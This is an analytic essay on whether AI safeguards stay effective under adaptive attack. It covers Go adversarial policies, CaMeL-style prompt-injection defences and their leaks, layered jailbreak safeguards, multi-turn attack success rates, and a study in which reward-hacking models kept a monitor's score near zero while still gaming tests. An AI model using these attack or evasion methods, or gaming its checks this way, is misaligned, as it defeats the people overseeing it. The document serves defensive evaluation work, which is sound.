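A longer record of attack and repair comes from programs that play the board game Go, the best of which far surpass human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo mainly by getting it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing them, a danger KataGo failed to detect.

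KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that a version from the end of 2023 never lost to the original opponent. They then trained that opponent further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won up to 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the newer attacks. Another opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version with a larger ring, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

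Tseng and colleagues also ran the cycle themselves. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest opponent until it stopped improving, then trained the opponent to beat the new version. At normal search depths, the final program lost at most a few percent of games to the opponents it had trained against. But the ninth opponent, which it had not yet trained against, won 42% of games against it even at high search depth. The team also trained another opponent without access to any of the intermediate versions. That opponent beat the final program in 81% of games at moderate depth, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

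All these opponents used some form of the ring attack. The variations look minor to human players, who can easily teach a beginner to defend against all of them, but the program seems to have learned to counter each one separately. Replacing its neural network with a different type didn't remove the weakness either. The nine rounds made the program harder to beat than the original when it searched deeply, but at shallower depths, the new opponent learned to beat it sooner than the first opponent had learned to beat the original.

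These experiments are from 2024 and tested Go programs, which differ from language models in many ways. Still, Go should have been an easy case, because the legal moves are fixed and the weakness to repair was known. Repeated retraining can also leave both sides partly successful. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) found in *NetGuise* that a tool for disguising internet traffic still deceived a censor's classifier 43.5% of the time after four rounds in which both sides retrained.

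### Telling a patch from an improvement

Some fixes only close one attack, while others also make the next one harder to find. The difference grows with every round. If finding an attack always takes seven hours and fixing it takes 24, the attacker has a working attack 77% of the time, no matter how many attacks the developer has fixed. If each fix instead makes the next search 50% longer, then after the tenth fix a search takes about 400 hours and the attacker has a working attack 6% of the time.

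Fixing attacks one at a time can eventually have the same effect if there are few of them. If there are N equally easy attacks and the developer has fixed k, the next search takes N/(N − k) times as long as the first. Ten fixes double the search time if there were 20 attacks at first, but add only 1% if there were 1,000. The Go results look like the case with many attacks, since each opponent could find another variation on the ring.

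Replaying old attacks can't distinguish the two kinds of fix, because both stop the attacks they were designed for. The final Go program would have passed such a test easily. The developer needs to measure how much effort the next attack takes after every fix. The same attackers should try the old version again alongside the new one, because otherwise an improvement in their skill may hide an improvement in the defence. The measured effort should include failed searches, as the red-teaming hours for Anthropic's classifiers show. It also helps to bring in attackers who took no part in earlier rounds, as Tseng and colleagues did with their separately trained opponent, and to check whether each new attack is a variation on an old one.

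By these standards, letting Anthropic's classifier see both halves of the exchange looks like a real improvement. It removed the blind spot behind both kinds of attack, and red-teamers then found about half as many high-risk attacks per attempt, although they found only two against that version. Retraining Gemini looks more like a mixture, because the best attacks succeeded less often but took no more queries to find.

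Broad fixes usually take longer to develop than narrow ones. Under the formula, a fix that takes two weeks instead of one hour has to make the next attack 336 times as hard to find to keep the attacker's share of time with a working attack the same. Few fixes are likely to achieve that. A developer can instead block the known attack within the hour, even crudely, and then work on the underlying weakness while the attacker searches for another attack.

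## What limits an optimiser's response

A developer doesn't have to keep repairing a control if no search can find a way past it, or if finding one would take more resources than anyone has. Several kinds of control come close to this, but each relies on an assumption that has failed in at least one case.

### Taking away the route

Prompt injection works because the same model processes a stranger's text and selects the assistant's next action. Separating these two jobs prevents the text from influencing which actions the assistant takes. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their retests. A leading example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

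Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the colleague who requested it by email this morning. Following the description of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system would handle this in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the email, extracts the colleague's address, fetches the report and sends it.
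2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, runs the plan and makes all the calls to the email and file tools.
3. When the plan needs something from the email, a second, quarantined model reads the email and returns a value, in this case the address. This model can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
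5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule about who may receive confidential reports.

Instructions hidden in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives them. But they can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Running the plan would then send the report there unless the policy check stopped it.

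Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL, with and without its policy checks, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also tested their own system, Randori. They tried nine attacks on each of 16 user tasks and repeated everything three times, though some of the CaMeL runs didn't finish.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
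| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

Separating planning from reading provided most of CaMeL's protection. In 97 of the 144 pairings, the attack needed an action that no plan for the user's task would contain, such as a money transfer when the user had asked for a summary of recent transactions. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. However, the attacks came with the benchmark. An adaptive attacker who knew how CaMeL works would leave the plan alone and try to change the values it uses, so the checks would probably matter more.

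Researchers disagree about the loss in task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls it comparatively modest and predicts that it will fall as models get better at writing plans. Garby and colleagues attribute it to rules that forbid actions the tasks require, which a better planner can't fix. They cite a similar result on 21 workplace-messaging tasks, where another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 with policies on.

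CaMeL's guarantee depends on untrusted text never needing to determine what the agent does next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states the condition that the quarantined model must control no part of the plan. One of the banking tasks broke this condition by asking the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever action the file named, so the attacker could again control what the agent did.

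The policy checks also depend on labels following information everywhere it goes, and Garby and colleagues found places where they don't. A secret can determine which branch of a program runs, but CaMeL labels variables only on the branch that runs. A variable that keeps its old value because the other branch was skipped therefore gets no label, although its value reveals the secret. CaMeL's retry loop also runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can trigger enough retries can recover all of it. These are constructed examples, and no attack in the tests used them.

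Randori closes these gaps, with a machine-checked proof that its labels follow the information. It also lets the planning model declare, before the system reads anything untrusted, that the plan may rely on certain data. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a task in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a text file describes, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without such declarations the attack fails, but so do some legitimate tasks. On a third model, Qwen3.7-plus, the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues had met the same kind of case and placed it outside what CaMeL is meant to stop. A rule about data sources can't distinguish a good payee from a bad one when the user wants untrusted text to determine who gets paid.

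### Proving that no attack exists

For image classifiers, one can prove that no small change to an image will alter the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed a method that makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

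Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

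The proof assumes the worst possible classifier. Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies together, and the label loses the most copies when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. In the example, this boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original image. A change of 0.3 moves the copies 0.6 standard deviations towards the boundary, which leaves the label with at least 75% of them. A change of 0.64 lowers that minimum to 50%, and beyond that the answer may flip. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker searches, so the protection lasts however much searching the attacker does.

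In practice, pA must be estimated from a sample. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, pA is only known to be at least about 0.9993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed about 1.6. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. The table shows how many photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, each method classified correctly with a guarantee.

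| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Noise removed before classification, σ = 0.5 (2023) | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Noise removed before classification, σ = 1.0 (2023) | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Several noise levels tried in turn (2024) | 55.8% | 41.0% | 25.2% |
| Noise level chosen for each image (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

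The last row shows Sun and colleagues' own method, which is meant to work well at both small and large radii. It beat the 2024 method at the two smaller radii, but the simpler 2023 method with σ = 0.5 beat both. All the results except Cohen's come from Sun and colleagues' tests. Even in the best of them, more than a third of the photographs had no guarantee at radius 0.5. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and almost ten times faster certification. The speed matters because standard smoothing took Sun and colleagues 14 seconds to certify one very small image.

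The proof covers only the kind of change it describes. A radius of 0.64 lets the attacker change a single pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is less than half a level per value. A slight rotation changes the picture far more than that. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that guarantees of this type are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

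A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer will stay the same under small changes to the input, but the answer can still be wrong. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a certificate for all of them. More seriously, if an attacker alters an image before the classifier sees it, the resulting wrong answer can be certified too. Papers on certification usually start from images whose true label is known, which a deployed system can't do. Certification also fits attacks on language models badly, because someone who plants a prompt injection can write whatever they like, and a guarantee about small changes to a text would exclude very few of their options.

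### A search that takes too long

Cryptographers rely on attacks taking too long, because they usually can't prove that an attack is impossible. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and an attacker who tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Every extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. In a good cipher, a key that is nearly right is no more useful than any other wrong key, so the attacker can't work from near misses the way the searches against language models did.

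This assumes that nobody will find a shortcut, and the main evidence is that capable people have looked for one and failed. SIKE shows that such evidence can mislead. It was a method for agreeing on secret keys, based on a 2011 scheme called SIDH and intended to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition for such methods on 5 July 2022. Twenty-five days later, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) described an attack that recovers the secret key on an ordinary computer.

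Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, lists how long the attack took on different versions of SIKE. It broke a challenge version, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in under five minutes. It broke the smallest version meant for real use in less than an hour, and the three larger ones in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. Castryck and Decru later cut the time for the smallest of these four to about ten minutes on a single processor core.

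Larger keys hardly helped SIDH against the new attack. According to slides for the talk *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2023), the best general attack until then took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of p, a prime number that sets the size of the system. That is more than 10³² steps for the smallest version and nearly 10²⁴ times as many for the largest. With the new attack, breaking the largest version took somewhat more than twenty times as long as breaking the smallest.

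The shortcut combined an existing theorem with extra information that the two parties exchange openly as part of the method. Researchers had already found attacks on some variants and uses of SIDH, which gave some warning, but the standard version had gone unbroken for eleven years. Those years, like the hours that red-teamers spent on Anthropic's classifiers, are evidence of how hard people searched with the ideas they had, but they don't limit what someone could do with a new idea.

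### Training against fresh attacks

Developers can also train a model to resist attacks, but how well this works depends heavily on whether the attacks come from a stored collection or from a new search during training. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for changes that fool the current version of the model and trains it to handle them.

A small example shows what can go wrong with a stored collection. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements, which are 1 and 0.2 for positive images and −1 and −0.2 for negative ones. It adds the first measurement to twice the second and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. An attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.5. A positive image normally scores 1.4, but lowering both measurements by 0.5 reduces its score to −0.1, so the classifier gets it wrong.

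The developer stores this attack and trains on it. One classifier that gets both the original and the stored attack right subtracts twice the second measurement from the first. It gives the original 0.6 and the stored attack 1.1, so it appears to have solved the problem. But an attacker can now lower the first measurement and raise the second, which brings the score down to −0.9, worse than before. A new search for attacks during training would have found this one immediately. Training against each new attack in turn favours a classifier that ignores the second measurement. That classifier gives a positive image a score of 1, and no permitted change can bring the score below 0.5.

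In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described adversarial training as the most successful of the defences that come without a proof. It relies on the search for attacks during training being at least as good as the attacker's. Early versions searched for each attack in a single step, and Cullen and colleagues recount that researchers responded with attacks that take several steps. Nobody can tell from the training alone whether a model is safe on a given image or the search missed an attack. The Go program KataGo went through nine rounds of retraining, each mainly against one finished opponent, and was still open to new variations on the ring attack.

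The computation required also limits the method. If each search takes ten steps, and each step requires about as much computation as a training update, training takes roughly eleven times as long. Searching for attacks on text takes far more computation. GCG needs 256,000 queries for each string, so generating new attacks for only 1,000 training examples would take 256 million queries, and later updates to the model would make those attacks outdated.

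### Several barriers at once

If three filters each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. This product rule is the usual argument for layering safeguards. It stops working when the filters tend to miss the same attacks. For two safeguards that let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of inputs, the share that gets past both is

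p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each safeguard misses 10%, independence gives 1%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, and perfect correlation gives 10%, so that the second safeguard adds nothing.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how far layering falls short. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Two were filters on the wording of the prompt, and two were probes of the model's internal activity. The others were an instruction that encourages refusal, a method that answers several scrambled copies of a prompt and takes the majority view, and a guard model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. They then ran an automated search for jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests, which adapted to each safeguard it faced.

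Without safeguards, the search succeeded on 74% of attempts. The guard model reduced this to 3%, the majority vote reduced it to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. The researchers then attacked the safeguards in combination.

| Safeguards | Predicted by the product rule | Requests on which every safeguard failed when attacked alone | Attack on the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
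| Six, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 2% | 2% |

The product rule is so inaccurate because it counts the model's own resistance six times, once for each safeguard. The undefended model already withstood the search on about a quarter of attempts, and most of the safeguards added nothing to that. Four of the six let the undefended model's answer through on at least 770 of 800 jailbreaks from the various searches. Using different mechanisms didn't make the safeguards fail on different requests, mainly because some requests were easy to get answered whichever safeguard was in place. The researchers found no pair of safeguards whose failures coincided measurably more than the results of two attack runs on the undefended model.

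The more careful prediction, in the second column of figures, was still too optimistic for the six safeguards combined. That combination did improve on its best member, which let through 65%, but none of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than its stronger safeguard. The result with all seven safeguards couldn't be distinguished from using the guard model alone.

The guard model also looked weaker against a different attack, in which another language model read each reply and reworded the request. This attack used about a thirtieth as many tries as the first search, but it got past the guard model on 19% of attempts, compared with 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed remark that 81% of these attempts still failed, but the attack also failed 78% of the time with no safeguard. The guard model therefore seems to have added very little protection against it, although the comparison is slightly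 unfair because searches against a safeguard began from the best prompts found without one.

Layering also made the model much less useful. The seven safeguards together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, while the undefended model refused 8%. Adding up the refusals of the individual safeguards would have predicted 60%, so nearly a quarter of the harmless requests were refused only when the safeguards were combined.

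The results show that a developer can't calculate the strength of combined safeguards from tests of each one alone. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the calculation overestimated the protection. However, the study's two models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2, date from 2023, and most of the safeguards were too weak individually for layering to add much, so the results don't show that strong layers fail together.

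### Drugs and vaccines

Medicine has a much longer record of using several barriers at once. Six years after penicillin came into use, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to it, but most human vaccines have kept working for decades. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) attribute this to two differences. Vaccines act before an infection takes hold, and they lead the immune system to attack many parts of the germ at once, while a drug typically interferes with one.

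Acting early limits how many options an optimiser can try. Germs mutate as they multiply, so a small population produces fewer variants. In rodents, vaccination against tuberculosis reduced the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Timing also matters for the HIV drug zidovudine, which routinely leads to resistance when given alone to people who already have HIV, but cut health workers' risk of infection fivefold when given just after exposure.

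When an optimiser has to defeat several independent measures at once, its chances of defeating each one multiply. Suppose one virus in 100,000 carries a mutation that defeats any given drug, and a patient carries 100 million viruses. About 1,000 will survive any one drug and can reproduce. If a doctor gives three drugs one after another, each will fail. If the patient takes all three together, and each requires a separate mutation, the chance that even one virus survives them all is about one in ten million. Combination therapy has improved outcomes for people with HIV largely by preventing resistance in this way, as long as they take the drugs consistently.

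After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin, and another person will have a different set. A mutation that helps a germ in one body may therefore be useless in the next. The best evidence that the number of targets matters comes from measles, a virus that readily escapes a single antibody in the laboratory but has not escaped its vaccine.

Resistance to vaccines has evolved where one of the two advantages was missing:

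- Vaccines against Marek's disease kept chickens from falling ill but didn't stop the virus from multiplying and spreading in them, and it evolved past two generations of vaccine.
- Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one target made of nine amino acids, and several single mutations are enough to escape it.
- *Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium of farmed fish, escaped its vaccine in four separate lineages. A single mutation in each disabled the same pathway and got round many kinds of immune attack at once.
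- One strain of pneumococcus exchanged genes with a strain the vaccine didn't cover, and so replaced the outer coat that carried all of the vaccine's targets.

The last two cases most closely resemble the failures of layered safeguards. The fish vaccine had many targets, but they shared a weakness, so the product rule didn't apply. To judge how long protection will last, it is therefore more useful to ask whether one change by the attacker could defeat several layers together than to count the layers.

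Kennedy and Read's explanation fits the exceptions well, but they developed it already knowing the exceptions, and resistance had clearly emerged against only three human vaccines. They also leave out the spread of strains that a vaccine never covered, which is common and amounts to displacement. In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, Kennedy and Read (2020) suggested testing the explanation in advance by using clinical trial samples to judge which new vaccines were most at risk. Vaccines continued to bring large public health benefits even where resistance appeared.

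### Secrecy

A virus gains little from resisting one of three drugs while the other two are killing it, but a human attacker can build on partial success if they can see it. Suppose two independent filters each let through one try in 1,000. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about a million tries on average. If the system reveals which filter blocked each attempt, the attacker can get past the first in about 1,000 tries, keep what worked, and get past the second in about 1,000 more. This assumes they can change one part of the attack without spoiling the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack by McKenzie and colleagues that defeated a series of safeguards one stage at a time.

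Withholding feedback can therefore slow a search greatly without changing the filters. For the same reason, Cullen and colleagues recommend showing an image classifier's certificates only to trusted people. A certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size will succeed, so an attacker who sees it can skip those changes.

But feedback is hard to withhold completely. The gap in CaMeL's retry loop reveals only one yes-or-no answer per run, yet 54 well-chosen answers are enough to identify a 16-digit card number. Attackers may also succeed without the information withheld from them, as the search against MELON did most of the time.

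Once attackers learn a secret, it no longer protects anything unless the defender can replace it, and a safeguard's design is usually harder to replace than a cryptographic key. Even a new key helps only until attackers find it. After Castryck and Decru improved their attack on SIKE, each new key for its smallest version would have given a user only about ten minutes of protection.

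## What evidence shows that a gain will last

The key-exchange protocol SIDH went unbroken for eleven years before an attack broke it within an hour on an ordinary computer, so a long run of failed attacks doesn't guarantee that a control will last. Some kinds of evidence are still much better than others, and the table compares six of them by what a good result rules out.

| Evidence | What a good result rules out | What may still defeat the control |
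|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | Attacks already in circulation | Any new attack |
| Generic automated search | New attacks that standard methods find within the budget | An attack that exploits the way the control works |
| Search designed around the control, with full knowledge of it | Protection that depends on secrecy or on an obviously weak assumption | An idea the testers didn't have |
| Skilled people with time and rewards | Weaknesses that ingenuity finds in the hours available | More hours, better tools or better people |
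| Proof under stated assumptions | Every attack that fits the assumptions, however long the search | An attack outside the assumptions |
| Field records after release | Failures that real attackers cause and somebody notices | Attacks nobody notices, and attackers who haven't tried yet |

The first four kinds of evidence run roughly from weakest to strongest, because each gives the attacker more to work with than the last. A proof is a different kind of evidence. Nasr and colleagues explain that formal definitions of security cover every possible attacker within some limit on computation, which no finite number of tests can do. But a proof about small changes to an image doesn't cover rotating the image.

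Field records show whether the assumptions hold, because real attackers don't have to respect them. Dutch theft records showed thieves switching to older cars, which no laboratory test of an immobiliser would have found. However, people who get dangerous advice from a chatbot don't report it the way owners report stolen cars. A year with few reports after release is therefore weaker evidence for an AI safeguard than for a car lock.

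### From one try to fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much a test misses if it stops after the attacker's first try. In each of their 21 scenarios, one AI model, the defender, does a job such as sorting support tickets or assessing suppliers, and a second model, the attacker, controls part of what the defender reads. The attacker wins if the defender's output breaks a specific rule, for example by accepting a conference paper whose review scores were too low. After a failure, the attacker sees the defender's reply and the checker's feedback and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender starts each round with no memory of the last.

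Three models played both roles, and each pairing played five contests in every scenario, for a total of 945. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

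A one-round test would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three. The success rates were still rising at round 15, so a more patient attacker would probably do better. (In an earlier abstract for the ICML conference, Jain and colleagues gave final rates of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

The averages also hide the models' different weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal another user's password in 30 of 60 contests but never got it to accept the weak paper. They got Gemini to reveal the password in 3 of 60 and to accept the paper in 26. Opus's lower average would mislead a buyer who cared about passwords.

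The team then replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The attacks worked in 67% of trials on the model they were found on, but in only 12% on the other two models. A developer who tests a new model with attacks collected on another model may therefore see most of them fail even if the new model is no better protected. How well attacks transferred also varied a lot, and those found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 72% of the time.

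### Fifteen models in conversation

In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with attacks spread over a conversation. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models from five companies. They also made 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could reword a refused request, adopt a role or escalate gradually. The table gives attack success rates for eight of the models.

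| Model | Single prompts | Attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks much better in conversations than against single prompts. But an attacker in a conversation can open with any of the single prompts and stop if it works, so a competent attacker with the same goals would succeed at least as often in conversation. The two tests must therefore have differed in some other way.

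The two tests used different attacks, and the Cisco team deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The second test also counted individual attacks, about five to a conversation, so the share of conversations in which at least one attack worked may be higher than the table suggests. A model that can see the whole conversation may also recognise what the attacker is doing. When Jain and colleagues gave defending models a memory of earlier rounds, the attacker won 17 of 54 contests, compared with 31 without it.

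The Nova results therefore don't show that persistence is harmless, but they do show that one test can't replace the other. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. A claim about a model also has to name its settings, because switching on reasoning in Grok halved the success rate in conversation.

Cisco tested the models without the filters that companies often add to their products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says these filters reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The report also used an existing dataset's labels of success and failure without rechecking them.

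### What 300 failures are worth

Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks on a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attack had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't exclude a success rate of almost 1%. At that rate, an attacker making another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

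The same is true for any number of tries. After n failures, the highest success rate p that the test can't exclude satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and at that rate another n tries have a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 300 tries has at most a 5% chance of ever succeeding, the tester needs about 17,500 failures in a row, or 58 times the attacker's number of tries.

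1% is the highest rate that fits the test, not the most likely one. If every rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of at least one success in the next 300 tries would be about 50%, which is still a poor basis for calling a safeguard secure.

All of this assumes that tries are independent, but real tries depend on one another in several ways. For example, attackers learn from earlier tries, which makes them more dangerous than the calculation implies. In three scenarios, Jain and colleagues allowed all attackers 15 tries but gave only some of them a record of their earlier tries and the replies. Those with a record won 13 of 36 contests, and those without won none. Opus won 11 of the 13 and GPT-5.4 won only two, so the benefit of a record may depend heavily on which model is attacking.

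Tries can also share a cause of failure, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance on each try, or that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker with one particular request has a 1% chance of success, whether they try once or 300 times. Real results lie between these extremes. In the benchmark, the support-ticket scenario accounted for 30 of the attackers' 108 wins, while six scenarios produced none.

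Finally, the defender may respond between tries, for example by banning the account. The 300th try is harder than the first for an attacker who has to open a new account after every few failures. Because these effects push in opposite directions, no single adjustment can correct the formula. The best approach is to let attackers make a long series of tries under realistic conditions and record when they succeed.

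### A monitor that reads zero

Testing a model trained by reward poses another problem, because training may have changed what the test measures. For example, in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on programming exercises. The model could see one test for each exercise and earned the reward by passing it, so it could score well by writing code that just returned the answer the visible test expected.

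Their main monitor measured how early in its written reasoning the model settled on its final answer. A hard-coded answer is available from the start, so settling early is suspicious. One version checked the reasoning at five points and another at one. Before training, the researchers gave each version pairs of answers, one hard-coded or otherwise exploitative and one honest. The monitors rated the exploitative answer as more suspicious about three quarters of the time, which was enough to pass their static test.

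They then subtracted a penalty based on the monitor's score from the reward and ran the training three times with each version, changing only the random seed between runs of the same version. To see what the models had learned, they ran 128 of each model's answers on hidden tests that were not used in the reward.

| Monitor and run | Passed the visible test but failed a hidden one | Passed all tests | Median monitor score |
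|---|---|---|---|
| Five points, first run | 16% | 42% | 0 |
| Five points, second run | 94% | 1% | 0 |
| Five points, third run | 88% | 3% | 0 |
| One point, first run | 93% | 1% | 0 |
| One point, second run | 13% | 30% | 0 |
| One point, third run | 9% | 34% | 0 |

In three of the six runs, the model did almost nothing but exploit the visible test, yet a developer who looked only at the monitor would have concluded that all six had gone equally well. The model's reasoning in those three runs had changed in a way that kept the monitor's score low, while its final answers still exploited the test. The average scores were no more helpful than the medians, since with the one-point monitor, the run with the most reward hacking had the lowest average.

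A third monitor, a probe of the model's internal activity, failed because the training program read it at a different position in the text from the one where the researchers had tested it. At the position used in training, its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three runs with this probe ended with at least 95% of answers exploiting the visible test. Developers who see a near-zero score from the start should therefore check that the monitor is working.

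Three runs per setting are enough to show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour, but not how often each outcome occurs. If one monitor had prevented heavy hacking in all three of its runs and another in none, a standard significance test would still have given p = 0.1. Three good runs in a row can't rule out a true failure rate of up to 63%. The study also included only one run without a monitor (98% hacking), so it can't show how much the monitors helped in the three better runs.

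Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their penalty made a low score unusually easy to reach, because it depended only on how each answer compared with others to the same exercise. Other monitors may be harder to satisfy without a real change in behaviour. But Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Developers need a measure of behaviour that is not part of the reward, such as the hidden tests, to know whether their monitor can be satisfied without a real change.

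### Designing a test

Evaluators first need to establish that the attack can work at all. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a model turns invoices into restocking orders, and the attacker tries to make it order more than 10,000 of an item. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on both sides, the attacker won 44 of 50 contests. Against the three stronger models, it won none of 45. In another scenario, the attacker tries to get a malicious link into an advert. It won none of 50 contests with gpt-oss-20b on both sides and none of 45 against the stronger models. Only the invoice result is good evidence that the stronger models are protected. The advert result may simply mean that nobody has found a way to attack any model in that scenario.

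A tester should also report attack success at several budgets, as the benchmark does by giving results for each round. A curve that has long been flat is more reassuring than one that was still rising when the budget ran out, though the attack on Data Sentinel shows that a flat curve can suddenly rise. The tester should spend the same budget attacking a version without the control.

A test with one attacker will underestimate the danger if other attackers can find attacks that it misses. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of their three attacking models, they had 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best model found alone, though part of the increase came from running three times as many contests. Testers should also repeat training with several random seeds and publish every run, because the best of Zhou and Tao's six runs, reported alone, would have made the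 results look much better than they were.

The way success is measured also needs checking, because a narrow rule can miss successful attacks. In a scenario about confidential supplier assessments, attackers won none of 45 contests under the main rule, which looked for confidential details in only one part of the output. A broader rule that searched the whole output counted 24 wins. Some of these were less serious because the model had only repeated something the attacker already knew, but the main result alone would have wrongly suggested that no confidential details appeared anywhere in the output.

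Testing also has to cover what the control leaves unprotected. If a company adds a safeguard to one model, the test should include its older models and, where possible, those of other companies. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking four models show how much that cost can vary between models. For a prompt-injection defence, the unprotected target may be another task the same assistant does.

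Lastly, testers have to repeat the test over time. A result holds only for the model version tested and the attack methods used at the time, and developers often change a hosted model without changing its name. As with a retest after a repair, the repeat test should use new attackers and include the unprotected version. If only the protected version does worse than before, the control itself is becoming less effective.

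### From test results to a safety case

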